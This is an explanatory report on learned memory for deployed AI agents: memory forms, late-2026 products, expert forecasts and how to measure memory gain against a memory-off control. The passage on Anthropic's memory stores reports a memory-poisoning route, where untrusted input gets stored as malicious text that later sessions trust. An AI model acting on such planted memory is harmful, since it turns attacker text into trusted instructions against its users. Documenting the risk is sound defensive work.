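# Whether learned memory will change what deployed AI agents can do, and how to detect it

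## What a deployed agent can remember, and what is in question

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools to carry out tasks with many steps. For example, it may handle a customer complaint by looking up the order, reading the refund policy and drafting a reply. Until recently, most agents began every task with no memory of earlier ones. By late 2026, the large AI companies were selling features that let an agent keep notes and procedures from one job to the next, and researchers were testing ways to alter the model itself after deployment. Learned memory means anything an agent keeps from its own past work that can alter its later work. People who study and sell these systems disagree about how useful it is, especially about whether an agent that has worked somewhere for months will be clearly more capable than an otherwise identical one installed yesterday.

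### The model, the context and the harness

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and produces a continuation, one small piece at a time. Billions of numbers inside the function, called weights, determine the continuation. Training sets the weights, and the vendor normally freezes them afterwards, so an accounts office and a law firm may be using exactly the same weights, and nothing that happens in either office changes them.

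Whatever the model needs for a particular job must therefore reach it as text. The context is the text the model receives for one step of its work, and it has a maximum length. The harness, which is the software around the model, decides what goes into the context. It puts in the standing instructions, a description of the tools and the new request, then calls the model. If the output is a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model carries nothing over between calls, so it can follow its own work only because the harness sends back the accumulated text each time. When the job ends, the harness drops that text, and the next job starts with the same weights and instructions as the first.

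By default, each session with an agent hosted by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, starts with a fresh context, and anything the agent has built up is lost when the session ends, according to the company's documentation, *Using agent memory*. Charles Packer, who co-wrote an early paper on the problem in 2023, gave an everyday example to Buntz (2025), in *Why Google AI’s Jeff Dean and Hugging Face’s CEO are backing a startup …*. A user mentions a peanut allergy in one conversation, opens a new one to ask for recipes, and gets suggestions that don't account for it. Packer's paper, on a system named MemGPT, proposed letting the model move information between its limited context and outside storage, much as a computer moves data between working memory and disk.

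The same gap appears at work. Suppose a firm has an agent that matches each incoming invoice to a purchase order and forwards it for approval. The firm's written procedure is to send invoices to the head of the department that placed the order. But invoices from one supplier always go to a particular manager, whichever department ordered. Everyone in accounts knows this, but it isn't written down. The agent sends the supplier's first invoice to the department head, who returns it with a short explanation. Without learned memory, the agent is liable to make the same mistake with every later invoice from that supplier.

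A habit of this sort is an unstated practice, a way of working that an organisation expects but has not written down. *O teu agente sonha?*, a column in the Portuguese newspaper Diário de Notícias, says that some company processes work only because somebody knows when to make an exception, whom to call and which figure to distrust. It adds that three directors sometimes have three versions of the same rule, in which case an agent has no single right practice to learn.

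### The forms that experience can take

IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), lists four layers of memory: session logs, notes, organised knowledge such as wikis, and text injected into the context. Agents can also remember through saved procedures and changed weights. Academic writing often uses a scheme from cognitive science, which *The Four Memory Types of Agent Memory* traces to a 2023 paper by Sumers and colleagues at Princeton. The scheme treats the context as working memory and divides long-term memory into semantic (facts), procedural (ways of doing things) and episodic (past events). For testing an agent, it is more useful to ask where a record is stored and how it gets back into the context, because those are the points where memory fails.

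A session log is the verbatim record of a job, with every message, tool call and result. A few months of invoices can make the log far longer than any context, with the department head's one line of explanation somewhere in the middle. So the agent may also write notes as it works, keeping only what seems likely to matter. According to IT之家, Anthropic treats each note as a prediction about what later work will need. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, advises storing what is hard to rediscover and prioritizing verified fixes over conversation histories. More notes may not help. In a video-game test by Anthropic, an older model with 413 files of notes made less progress than a newer one with ten, though the models differed in much besides their notes.

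An agent can organise its accumulated notes into a knowledge base, perhaps with linked pages for each supplier. It can also save procedures for doing tasks. *Agent Memory Patterns* (Kellogg, 2026) lists such "skills" among the common kinds of changeable memory, alongside files and blocks of text. A procedure may be a list of steps or a program, and a program has the advantage that the agent can run it to see whether it works.

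Other text goes into the context at the start of every session, without a search. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026), a Hungarian report on the same research, describes a system that divides memory this way, making frequently used facts directly available to later sessions and leaving rarer details in searchable files. Text loaded at the start always reaches the model, but it takes up room even in the many jobs where it is irrelevant.

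Everything described so far is written memory, which is text or code kept outside the model. The model's weights stay the same. Weight learning stores the lesson by changing those weights after deployment, so there is no file in which someone could read or correct it. The table shows what each form would store in the invoice case.

| Form | What it holds | How it reaches a later job |
|---|---|---|
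| Session log | The whole exchange, with the department head's reply | The agent searches the log, or a later review reads it |
| Note | One line naming the supplier and the manager | The agent opens the file, or the harness selects it |
| Knowledge base | A page on the supplier: approver, contract, usual errors | The agent follows an index or runs a search |
| Saved procedure | A routing script that checks the supplier's name first | The agent runs the script |
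| Text loaded at the start | The same line as the note | The harness supplies it in every session |
| Changed weights | No separate record, only a greater tendency to pick the manager | It acts whenever the model runs |

### One lesson, from event to changed action

The department head's reply is the event. The chain can break even here, because many corrections never reach the agent. If the department head is in a hurry, she may pass the invoice to the right manager herself, and the agent's log will then show a job that ended without complaint.

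If the reply does arrive, the agent has to write something down, and some agents don't. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post about Continual-ARC, a benchmark in which small grid puzzles return later with fresh inputs, reports that one harness went through 600 sessions without creating the store that was meant to last between them. A note also needs the right scope. "Invoice 4471 goes to the manager" is true but too narrow to help with later invoices, while "Invoices go to the manager" is so broad that it would misdirect every other supplier's bills. The Diário de Notícias column describes an overly broad note in a memory shared by several agents, where one agent records a commercial exception as a rule and the next day the others apply it to all customers. A useful note includes the supplier, the manager, who gave the correction and when, so that somebody can later judge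 whether it still holds.

Consolidation is a review of past records, done between jobs, to correct, merge and reorganise memory. Anthropic calls it "dreaming" in its product. Its documentation page *Dreams* explains that agents write to memory locally and bit by bit, so over many sessions a store fills with duplicates, contradictions and stale entries. A review can also check a note against the log. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model kept repeating a wrong move in a game until such a check corrected a misplaced landmark in its notes. For the invoice agent, consolidation might merge four separate corrections into one clear rule. It might equally delete the exception because it contradicts the firm's written procedure, or turn a coincidence into a rule after two invoices from another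 supplier go to the same manager. If the manager has left the firm and the logs don't show it, the review will keep an outdated rule.

When the supplier's next invoice arrives, the note has to get into the context. Either the harness selects entries automatically or the model searches for them. Lorica describes a harness with automatic selection on Continual-ARC that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but picked only six memory entries, before seeing the task. The right rule was among them in 40 of the 154 times a puzzle recurred and its rule was available, about a quarter. A model that searches for itself can miss the note in other ways, for example if the note is filed under the supplier's trading name but the invoice carries the parent company's name.

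Finally, the model has to act on what it reads. *Told what to keep, they keep it* reports that another harness in the same benchmark showed the model its saved skills on nearly all of 175 returns, but this had no effect because the skills held only general advice. The equivalent in an accounts office would be "Check approvers carefully." Even a precise note has to be weighed against the other text in the context, and the invoice agent's standing instructions still send every invoice to the department head. A model may reasonably follow the official procedure instead of the note.

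These losses multiply. If writing, consolidation, retrieval and use each succeed independently 80 percent of the time, the lesson changes the action in only about 41 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The numbers are invented, but they show why a well-kept folder of notes is poor evidence that an agent has improved. They also show why a tester who finds no improvement should look for the step where the lesson was lost before concluding that memory does nothing.

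### What the products offered in late 2026

Anthropic sells memory at two levels. For developers who build their own harness, Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents file operations. The model issues commands to view, create, edit or delete files in a memory folder, and the developer's software carries them out on storage the developer controls. The system adds an instruction telling the model to check the folder before doing anything else and to assume that its context may vanish at any moment. In the documentation's example, an agent lists the folder and opens a file of service guidelines before helping to answer a customer's ticket.

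Anthropic offers memory stores for Managed Agents, its ready-made harness. The guide *Claude Managed Agents* dates their launch to April 2026 and the launch of dreaming to May. A store is a folder of text documents that the agent reads and writes with its ordinary file tools. According to *Using agent memory*, a session can have up to eight stores, each store can hold up to 10,000 memories, and the customer can make a store read-only. The agent's reads and writes appear in the session's event record, so an investigator can check whether it opened the relevant note. Each change creates a version that nobody can alter, but the system may delete old versions after 30 days, so a firm needs to export the history to be sure of keeping it longer. In the June 2026 version of *Using agent memory*, Anthropic also warned that an agent reading untrusted material could be tricked into storing malicious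 text, which later sessions would read as trusted memory.

A dream takes one memory store and between 1 and 100 past session records, and produces a new store. It leaves the old store unchanged, and the customer can compare the two and discard the new one. At launch, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) said that dreaming looks for recurring mistakes, methods that several agents arrive at, and preferences that a team shares. It also said that customers could let dreaming update memory automatically or review the changes first. As of November 2026, memory stores were still in beta and dreaming was a research preview.

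OpenAI's counterpart is in Codex, its coding agent, which can carry over stable preferences, recurring workflows, project conventions and known pitfalls once the user switches the feature on, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. *Codex Built-In Memory Deep Dive* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex first extracts memories from past sessions, then consolidates them and stores the results in files on the user's own machine. Another feature, OpenAI's *Chronicle*, builds memories from what is on the user's screen. ChatGPT has a separate memory in the cloud, and *Dreaming V3 and the Codex CLI Memory Stack* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that this memory does not include conventions Codex learns in a developer's terminal. Google and Microsoft have sold comparable features to developers since 2025, Google as Memory Bank on its cloud platform and Microsoft within its Foundry agent service.

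The Anthropic and OpenAI features are all written memory. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the Japanese internet company Rakuten claims 97 percent fewer first-pass errors. The legal-software firm Harvey claims a roughly sixfold rise in completion rates with Anthropic's dreaming feature. Anthropic published both figures without explaining what the firms compared, so they don't show how much of the gain came from memory.

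### Long contexts, document search and written instructions

Three other things can make an agent look as if it had learned. One is a long context, which lets the model see more of the current job. Some harnesses extend it by compaction, which replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary. Anthropic recommends using compaction together with memory, which keeps the information that must not be lost in the summary. But a long context by itself ends with the session. A harness could paste all the old session logs into each new context, and that would count as learned memory in its crudest form. *Context Is Not Memory for Agent Systems* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, argues against this from experience, reporting that retrieval gets worse, answers get slower, and the model starts to treat outdated information as new instructions.

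A new agent can search company documents from its first day, so search can't explain why an agent with six months of experience should do better. Search also can't return what nobody wrote down, so it wouldn't help with the supplier's invoices. The boundary between document search and learned memory is less clear when an agent spends many sessions turning a document collection into its own wiki, as Anthropic had Claude do. The wiki counts as learned memory because the agent's past work produced it, but its facts were already in the documents, and a new agent with the same files and enough time could build another.

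Written instructions come from people. In Codex they go into a file named AGENTS.md, and OpenAI advises teams to keep binding rules there or in other checked documentation, with memories as a helpful extra. If the head of accounts adds the supplier to the official procedure, the agent will start to route its invoices correctly without having learned anything, and so will a brand-new agent. Text counts as learned memory if it came out of the agent's own work. Being in a memory store is not enough, since Anthropic lets customers fill one with reference material before any agent has run.

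### The two questions

The question is how much learned memory will change an agent's effective capability, meaning what it achieves in its actual workplace at a given cost and with a given amount of human help. Remembering how to handle one supplier's invoices makes little difference. But a firm has hundreds of such practices, and an agent that learned most of them might need far less supervision than a new one. An agent that lost most of its lessons before it could act on them would need about as much supervision as on its first day.

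Lorica points out that an agent can complete 95 percent of its tasks without getting any better at them, and recommends comparing it with an identical agent that starts every task with its memory wiped. Without this memory-off control, a firm that sees the fiftieth invoice reach the right manager cannot tell whether the cause was a note in the agent's memory, a new line in the procedure, or a better model from the vendor.

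## What each side expects, and what would count against it

Most of the public argument about learned memory uses the term "continual learning", which some people apply only to weight learning and others to learned memory of any kind, including a good file of notes. Nearly everyone in the argument accepts that current agents learn from experience less well than people do. They disagree about how much that limits agents, and about whether notes, longer contexts and better models can make up for it.

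### The case for a large effect

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made the best-known version of the case in an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. He estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help draft essays. He rated the results five out of ten and kept hiring people because the models, unlike his editors, didn't get better with practice.

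Patel's analogy is a saxophone lesson. A child blows into the instrument, hears the result and adjusts. If the teacher instead dismissed each student at the first mistake and wrote instructions for the next one, who had never held a saxophone, Patel thinks no instructions, however refined, would produce a player. He thinks people who keep rewriting a model's prompt are in the same position as that teacher. He grants that models learn within a session. After he rewrote several paragraphs of a draft himself, the model's suggestions for later paragraphs improved, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. Summarising the session helped only partly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would undo an optimisation it had worked out with him because the summary left out the reason for it.

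Six months later, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) added an example from biology. At a dinner, a biologist told Patel that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there replied that this was a textbook case for training an image classifier. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and nobody will pay for a separate training process for every small task in every laboratory, whereas a human assistant picks up such things from a few corrections.

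Patel also argues that a vendor could in principle combine what thousands of copies of an agent learn in different jobs, whereas a firm's accountants can't merge their memories. In June 2025 he thought such a system might become superintelligent quite rapidly without further advances in algorithms. By December he expected slower gains, with the first thousand agents working as consultants each learning a great deal and the next thousand learning less. He also expected rival companies to copy whatever worked.

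The two claims are in tension. Patel argues that on-the-job learning is valuable because so much of it is specific to one company. But knowing that one supplier's invoices go to a particular manager is useless to a copy of the agent at another firm. Pooling helps only with lessons that hold across employers, so if an agent became much more useful after months in one office, that would not by itself show that pooled learning will be fast.

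An agent that did an experienced editor's whole job with its memory wiped every night would be strong evidence against Patel's view, because it would show that the job does not depend on learning in the way he thinks. A small memory gain, the difference in performance between an agent with its memory and its memory-off control, would not refute him if it came from today's products, since he expects little from written notes.

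His evidence is also narrow, because it comes largely from one person's use of early 2025 models on tasks where taste decides the result. By September 2026 his team had handed some of this work to an agent, according to a sponsor's message published with Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The agent uses a file of his preferences to suggest edits to rough cuts, then sends him candidate clips. He still employs editors, and an advertisement is poor evidence of how well the agent works. It is also unclear whether the agent wrote the file itself, as learned memory requires.

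### Why notes might not be enough

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle. A quotation from his November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast points to a deeper cause: "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." If he is right, storing more experience will help less than one might hope, because the model will draw a narrower lesson from each event than a person would.

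In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel later estimates that a person meets about 200 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, between birth and adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as much. This comparison doesn't settle how quickly an agent can pick up a firm's habits, because it leaves out everything people learn without words and concerns training, whereas an agent reading a note is using a model that has already learned a great deal. The more direct test is transfer, meaning memory gain on kinds of task the agent has not met before. If notes from handling invoices also made an agent better at chasing late payments, that would count against the view that models get only narrow lessons from experience.

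In *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives another reason to doubt notes. He pasted paragraphs of an unpublished essay from 2012 into ChatGPT. After five paragraphs it was unsure who the author was. After four more it named him but could not give a specific reason. Lee takes this as tacit knowledge, which models acquire in training and can't fully put into words. People keep acquiring such knowledge every day, but a model with frozen weights has no reliable way to do so. A note can record which manager approves a supplier's invoices, but it is much harder to write down why an invoice looks wrong to someone who has read ten thousand of them.

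Lee's argument is weakest where it infers what a model can use from what it can explain. Old examples kept in a file might let a model recognise a pattern that no one, including the model, could state as a rule. If an agent with a large store of past cases came to match experienced staff at spotting suspicious invoices, and an agent with only written rules did not, written memory would be carrying tacit knowledge after all.

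Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed go further. Their "big world hypothesis", set out in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations need continual updating. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way, so they have a commercial interest in the claim. If they are right, a frozen agent should perform worse as its workplace changes. If a memory-off agent held its performance for a year, through new suppliers and reorganised departments, and nobody had been updating its instructions, that would count against their view.

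### What familiarity is worth to people

The premise about people can be measured. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), a paper from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found that the maintainers of a code base finish its tasks several times faster than skilled outsiders. The outsiders could already program, so much of the gap presumably comes from knowing that particular code, though maintainers may also differ in other ways.

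This result supports Patel on the value of familiarity, but it concerns speed. If agents resemble people here, months of service might make them quicker and cheaper at jobs they could already finish, without enabling them to do new ones. The result also doesn't establish what the maintainers know. Some of their knowledge must be facts that an agent can find by reading, such as where a function is. The rest is judgement about what a change is likely to break, which an agent may not be able to get from reading.

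Figures on output by length of service could extend the comparison beyond programming, but they can mislead. Weak performers tend to leave, so long-serving staff can look better than newcomers even where nobody has learned anything. Staff also learn general skills that they would take to their next employer, whereas the question about agents is what they learn in one place. A memory-off control shows how an agent performs without what it has learned, but employers have no equivalent test for staff.

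Other figures in the debate are only impressions, and they shouldn't be used to predict how long an agent will need to learn a job. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel repeats a common remark that employees take six months or more to become net productive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, says that in many jobs it takes years. He also passes on a Claude model's estimate that people spend one hour learning for every two hours working, and that a little less than half of that learning happens on the job.

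### Other limits on what agents can do

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Patel's June essay but thought it overstated how much a lack of learning currently holds agents back. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, he argued that something else limits agents on many, and probably most, useful tasks. His example was software engineering, where agents at the time could not match what a person could do in three hours. He thought they failed because they were bad at acting as agents or generally confused, and saw little sign that a lack of experience in the job was the cause.

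Greenblatt also disputed that machine learning differs in kind from how people learn at work. He argued that people mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust. Reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to favour actions that score well, could do something similar using both outside feedback and the model's own checks. He said that models are less reliable than people at judging their own work, especially once training pushes them to satisfy that judgement, and that they learn less from each example, but he regarded both as differences of degree that were shrinking. He thought simple fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, and that no company had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product.

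The software example is now dated. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that some of the company's engineers no longer wrote any code. Both sides can cite this as evidence. Agents improved greatly without learning on the job, as one would expect from Greenblatt's argument. But as general incompetence causes fewer failures, missing local knowledge may cause a larger share of those that remain, which would support Patel. In September 2026 John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, still blamed models' limits on poor judgement and poor self-checking when he spoke to Patel, which is closer to Greenblatt's diagnosis than to Patel's.

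The diagnosis is hard to confirm because confusion and unfamiliarity can look alike. A capable temp may also send an invoice to the wrong person on her first morning. One way to distinguish the two is to collect a new agent's failures, add the missing local fact to the context and run each task again. If most of the failures disappear, Greenblatt's claim is wrong for that workplace. If the agent still fails with the fact in its context, memory was not the obstacle.

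Greenblatt's reply also limits how much we can infer from pooling. He estimated that a human lifetime involves roughly 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth. A model that learned as efficiently as the best people, using the same amount of computation, would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. He concluded that either models will remain less efficient learners for some time, or efficient learning will take much more computation per example than a brain uses. In the second case, agents might learn well from their work but be too expensive for an ordinary office to run that way.

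### Whether a longer context could do the same work

Amodei thinks on-the-job learning may be unnecessary for most of what people want from AI. He told Patel that customers of Claude Code rarely complain that it doesn't know their code base or hasn't worked at the company for a year. An engineer might need six months to understand a code base, but the model reads it into its context. He said learning within a context resembles human learning on the job but is somewhat weaker and shorter-lived, and he compared a million tokens to days or weeks of human reading. He thought this, together with the broad knowledge models gain in training, might be enough for AI at the level of "a country of geniuses in a data center". Anthropic was also working on continual learning, and he saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

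Patel objected that programming is a special case because the code is an external record of what the team has done. Few other jobs have such a record. Amodei answered that whatever a person needed to learn could come through the context if the information was available. That condition is hard to meet when a practice is unstated. In the invoice case, only the record of old approvals might contain the information.

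Context size may be a smaller obstacle than it seems. Patel estimates that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to roughly two million words over six months of full-time work (26 weeks × 40 hours × 2,000). Lee puts the limit for leading models at around one million tokens, where it has stayed for a couple of years, and Transformer notes that Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could take about two million. An agent's logs run much longer than what a person reads, and an editor's experience includes pictures and sound, but these limits are still close to the size needed. It is less certain that a model can use so much text well. When Patel raised the decline in quality at long lengths, Amodei replied that it may occur when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones, and called longer contexts an engineering problem.

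In June 2026 Patel returned to this in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, and concluded that what an agent learns must go back into its weights. He now stated the opposing case fairly fully, that six months of work might simply fit into the context, but rejected it, partly because some skills can't be rehearsed. A company can run a thousand copies of an agent on the same programming task, but not on the same election campaign or court case, so an agent must learn such work from scarce real experience. He also read Amodei's remark about context length as a hint that training on short tasks doesn't fully prepare a model for long ones. And he argued that an ever-growing context doesn't scale, whereas people compress what they learn, which helps them to generalise.

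That conclusion leaves out consolidation, which compresses experience without changing the weights. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation as a way for agents to function as if they were learning on the job, without any breakthrough in updating weights. Mowshowitz made similar suggestions. Patel could start each session with a selection of his past rewrites, and a comment in the code could explain why an optimisation should stay, so that the agent sees the reason when it considers removing it. Mowshowitz also pointed out that employers spend years training people and very little time training their AI tools, so comparing the two unfairly favours people.

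Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI made the strongest claim for better base models. According to Transformer, he wrote that continued scaling (training larger systems with more data and computation) will produce something indistinguishable from human learning, with no separate effort to build it.

A firm could test this family of views by comparing an older model that has six months of memory with a newer model that has none, on the same work and at the same cost. If the newer model does better, the firm could have done just as well by waiting for an upgrade. If the older model keeps doing better through several releases, experience adds something that better training doesn't. The firm could also give a new agent the old one's raw logs and all the company's documents. If the new agent catches up within days, the old one's months of service were useful only for collecting text.

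### Learning by degrees, or late and then fast

By December 2025 Patel no longer expected much of a turning point. He compared continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and which has improved with each generation since. He predicted that in 2026 companies would release something called continual learning, that it would be real progress, and that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. The products described earlier fit the first of these predictions reasonably well, although they offer only written memory.

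A forecast of gradual progress fits almost any result unless it includes numbers. A testable version is that memory gain on a fixed set of tasks rises from one product generation to the next. Several generations with no rise would count against it, as would a single release after which agents suddenly learned as well as new staff. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer what full human-level learning would require. The system would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving, and absorb the result without overwriting old memories. He thought a much-praised Google method had probably just reduced forgetting a little.

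Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects progress to be gradual at first and fast later. In his reply to Patel, published with the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he recalls that the scenario had companies adding a training run every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. He expected AI systems to become superhuman programmers first and then speed up research on everything else, bringing advances that seem to belong in 2032 a few months after that.

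The research group Forethought makes a similar argument in more detail in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It accepts that current models need far more data than people do and generalise less well, but it expects AI systems to get good at AI research anyway and then invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. A learning method often works well on new tasks, even though a model trained with it may not. AlphaZero's method, for instance, mastered both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess plays Go badly.

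After that, the remaining obstacle would be access to real work. For a common job, a thousand people could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would yield about 300 years of experience. Skills specific to one role would take longer, because the system would have to shadow the one person doing the job. Companies might also refuse to share data that could help competitors, and Forethought acknowledges that refusal is the strong default today. It suggests that a model trained on a company's data could work only for that company. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the research speed-up.

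The argument depends on AI systems transforming AI research before they can learn as people do. Patel finds that very implausible, because systems without a child's ability to learn would have to solve a problem that has defeated researchers for most of a century. Simulated tasks also differ from work in actual offices. To examine this gap, Forethought proposes developing a learning method on programming and mathematics, then trying it on specialised accounting software or old government computer systems. Failure there would weaken the forecast well before anyone could observe a whole economy. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel that if 2036 arrived without superintelligence, his default explanation would be persistent failure to generalise, along with unsolved continual learning, though he thought that outcome unlikely.

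### The dated forecasts

Patel and Amodei have given odds on nearly the same event, so their forecasts are the easiest to compare. The event is an AI video editor becoming, after six months of working with Patel, as good as a human editor who has worked with him for the same time.

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 that AI learns as well on the job as a person, in any white-collar work | Dwarkesh Podcast |
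| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | Even odds by the end of 2028 | Dwarkesh Podcast |
| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | About a decade for agents to overcome their shortcomings, including the lack of continual learning | Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* |
| Patel, December 2025 | An early version in 2026, human level after another 5 to 10 years | Patel |
| Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, by January 2026 | A satisfying solution during 2026 | Transformer |
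| Amodei, February 2026 | Roughly even odds of the AI editor within one to three years | Patel |

Amodei and Douglas work for a company that sells agents, and Amodei called his estimate a hunch. Douglas's forecast depends on what counts as satisfying. Even the editor forecast is a flawed test of learned memory, because a much better model might match the experienced human on its first day. Amodei could then be right without the agent having learned anything in Patel's office.

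### What the positions predict

Few of these people have stated their views as predictions about memory gain. The entries below are inferences from the mechanisms they describe.

| Position | Gain with months of service | Transfer to new tasks | Dependence on model strength | Speed of learning unstated practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning is the main obstacle (Patel) | Small with notes; large and still rising at six months once agents learn as people do | Weak with notes, strong later | A stronger model alone leaves a large gap behind experienced staff | Slow and patchy now; later as fast as a new employee |
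| Models draw narrow or purely verbal lessons (Sutskever, Lee) | Levels off once the notes hold what words can express | Little | More training of the same kind helps less than a new way of learning | Quick for a rule somebody states, slow for judgement |
| Other limits matter more (Greenblatt) | Small while general mistakes cause most failures | Improves as models get better at judging their own work | High, since better models learn more from each correction | Depends on how often feedback arrives |
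| Context and better models suffice (Amodei, Lambert) | Early and then flat; a new agent with the same records catches up | Comes mostly from the base model | A newer model without memory overtakes an older one with it | Days, if the records show the practice |
| Progress by degrees (Patel, December 2025) | Rises with each product generation | Rises slowly | Moderate, alongside better memory methods | Shortens over several years |
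| Late and then fast (Kokotajlo, Forethought) | Modest until AI research speeds up, then large | Strong once a better learning method exists | Depends on models good enough to do AI research | Eventually as fast as a human apprentice, or faster |

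## Calculating how much of an agent's performance comes from memory

These positions predict different gains from memory, so testing them requires separating the effect of memory from everything else that affects an agent's results. Suppose the invoice agent sends 80 percent of invoices to the right person in January and 92 percent in June. Even if the model and the written procedure stayed the same, fewer unusual suppliers may have sent invoices in June, or staff may have got better at describing what they want. Either change could explain the whole rise, even if the agent remembered nothing.

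Conversely, an agent's score can stay flat even when memory is helping. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) had agents answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names. They renamed the tables halfway through, so part of what the agents had learned became wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often scored zero on these questions without its history, but mostly avoided this with its full history in the context. Memory was preventing failures, which a check for rising scores would not have detected.

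A high score doesn't show that an agent learned much from memory either. When the same researchers gave two models a notepad that lasted from task to task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 18.2 percent of the improvement still possible for it, and GPT-5.4 made 7.8 percent. GPT-5.4 had the higher average score because it started from a better position, though the margins of error on the scores overlapped.

### Setting up the control

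The memory-off control must differ from the agent under test only in having its memory wiped, so the model version, harness, tools and standing instructions all stay the same. Anything that makes a particular invoice hard then affects both runs equally and cancels out when the tester subtracts one result from the other.

The tester has to decide what counts as memory. *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's history and written experience from the state of its workspace, because a later task may need a table or program that an earlier one produced. If a tester deletes last month's reconciled ledger along with the agent's notes, the control run will fail because a file is missing, and memory will look more useful than it is. The tester should therefore remove only the notes from the control run and keep the work products.

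Chen and colleagues compare three conditions, Reset, Frozen and Evolving, which differ in whether the agent keeps its earlier state and whether it can continue updating it. An office can use the frozen condition to check whether updating the memory helps. If a copy of the agent's memory from March does as well in June as the memory the agent has kept revising, three months of revision have added nothing. The researchers also separate retries from learning. An agent that gets a job right on its second attempt, after reading an error message, has recovered within that job but may remember nothing about it the next day. The runs being compared should therefore allow the same number of attempts.

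"Memory off" can mean an empty memory folder or no memory feature at all. An agent with an empty folder still checks it and writes notes that the tester will delete, so comparing against this agent measures only the value of the notes. Comparing against an agent without the feature also measures how much the feature itself lowers performance, which can be a large effect. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) found that a small model solved 18 of 100 new puzzles in an agent harness with its memory wiped, but 31 in a simple loop without the harness. A comparison made entirely inside the harness would not have shown that loss.

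Both runs also need repeating, because a model can give different answers to the same request. Also, 200 invoices handled with one set of notes all share the quirks of those notes, so they are not 200 independent trials of memory. A second agent starting with no notes might correctly record the supplier's exception that the first one garbled. Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times per task, possibly with the problems in a different order each time.

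### Memory gain and the share learned

Memory gain is a subtraction:

`memory gain = performance with memory − performance of the control`

If the agent routes 88 percent of invoices correctly with its memory and 80 percent without it, the gain is eight percentage points. For errors or costs, where lower is better, the gain is the figure without memory minus the figure with it.

An eight-point gain is a larger share of the possible improvement for an agent that started at 90 percent than for one that started at 40. Asawa and colleagues therefore also divide the gain by the difference between the control's score and the best possible score. Going from 80 to 88, for example, is a gain of 40 percent, because 20 points were available. This puts different tasks on one scale, but it exaggerates changes near the top. An agent that falls from 95 to 90 with memory has a gain of −100 percent, although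 it lost only five points.

The gain from memory also depends on when the tester measures it. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), which studies agents doing machine-learning research, measures the effect of earlier experience separately on the starting point, the exploration and the final outcome. An agent with notes may start close to a good answer but finish no better than its control if both have plenty of time.

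Performance can also mean how much help an agent uses. Lenton and colleagues charge an agent one unit for each wrong answer and each worked example it requests, up to a fixed budget, and charge the full budget if it fails. In an accounts office a unit could be a correction from a colleague or a question to one. Their formula for the share learned is:

`L = (U0 − U) / (U0 − U*)`

U is the average share of the feedback budget that the agent uses with memory, U0 is the share its control uses, and U* is the share the same agent would use with perfect memory. With perfect memory, the agent would use as much feedback as the control the first time it gets each task and none when the task repeats.

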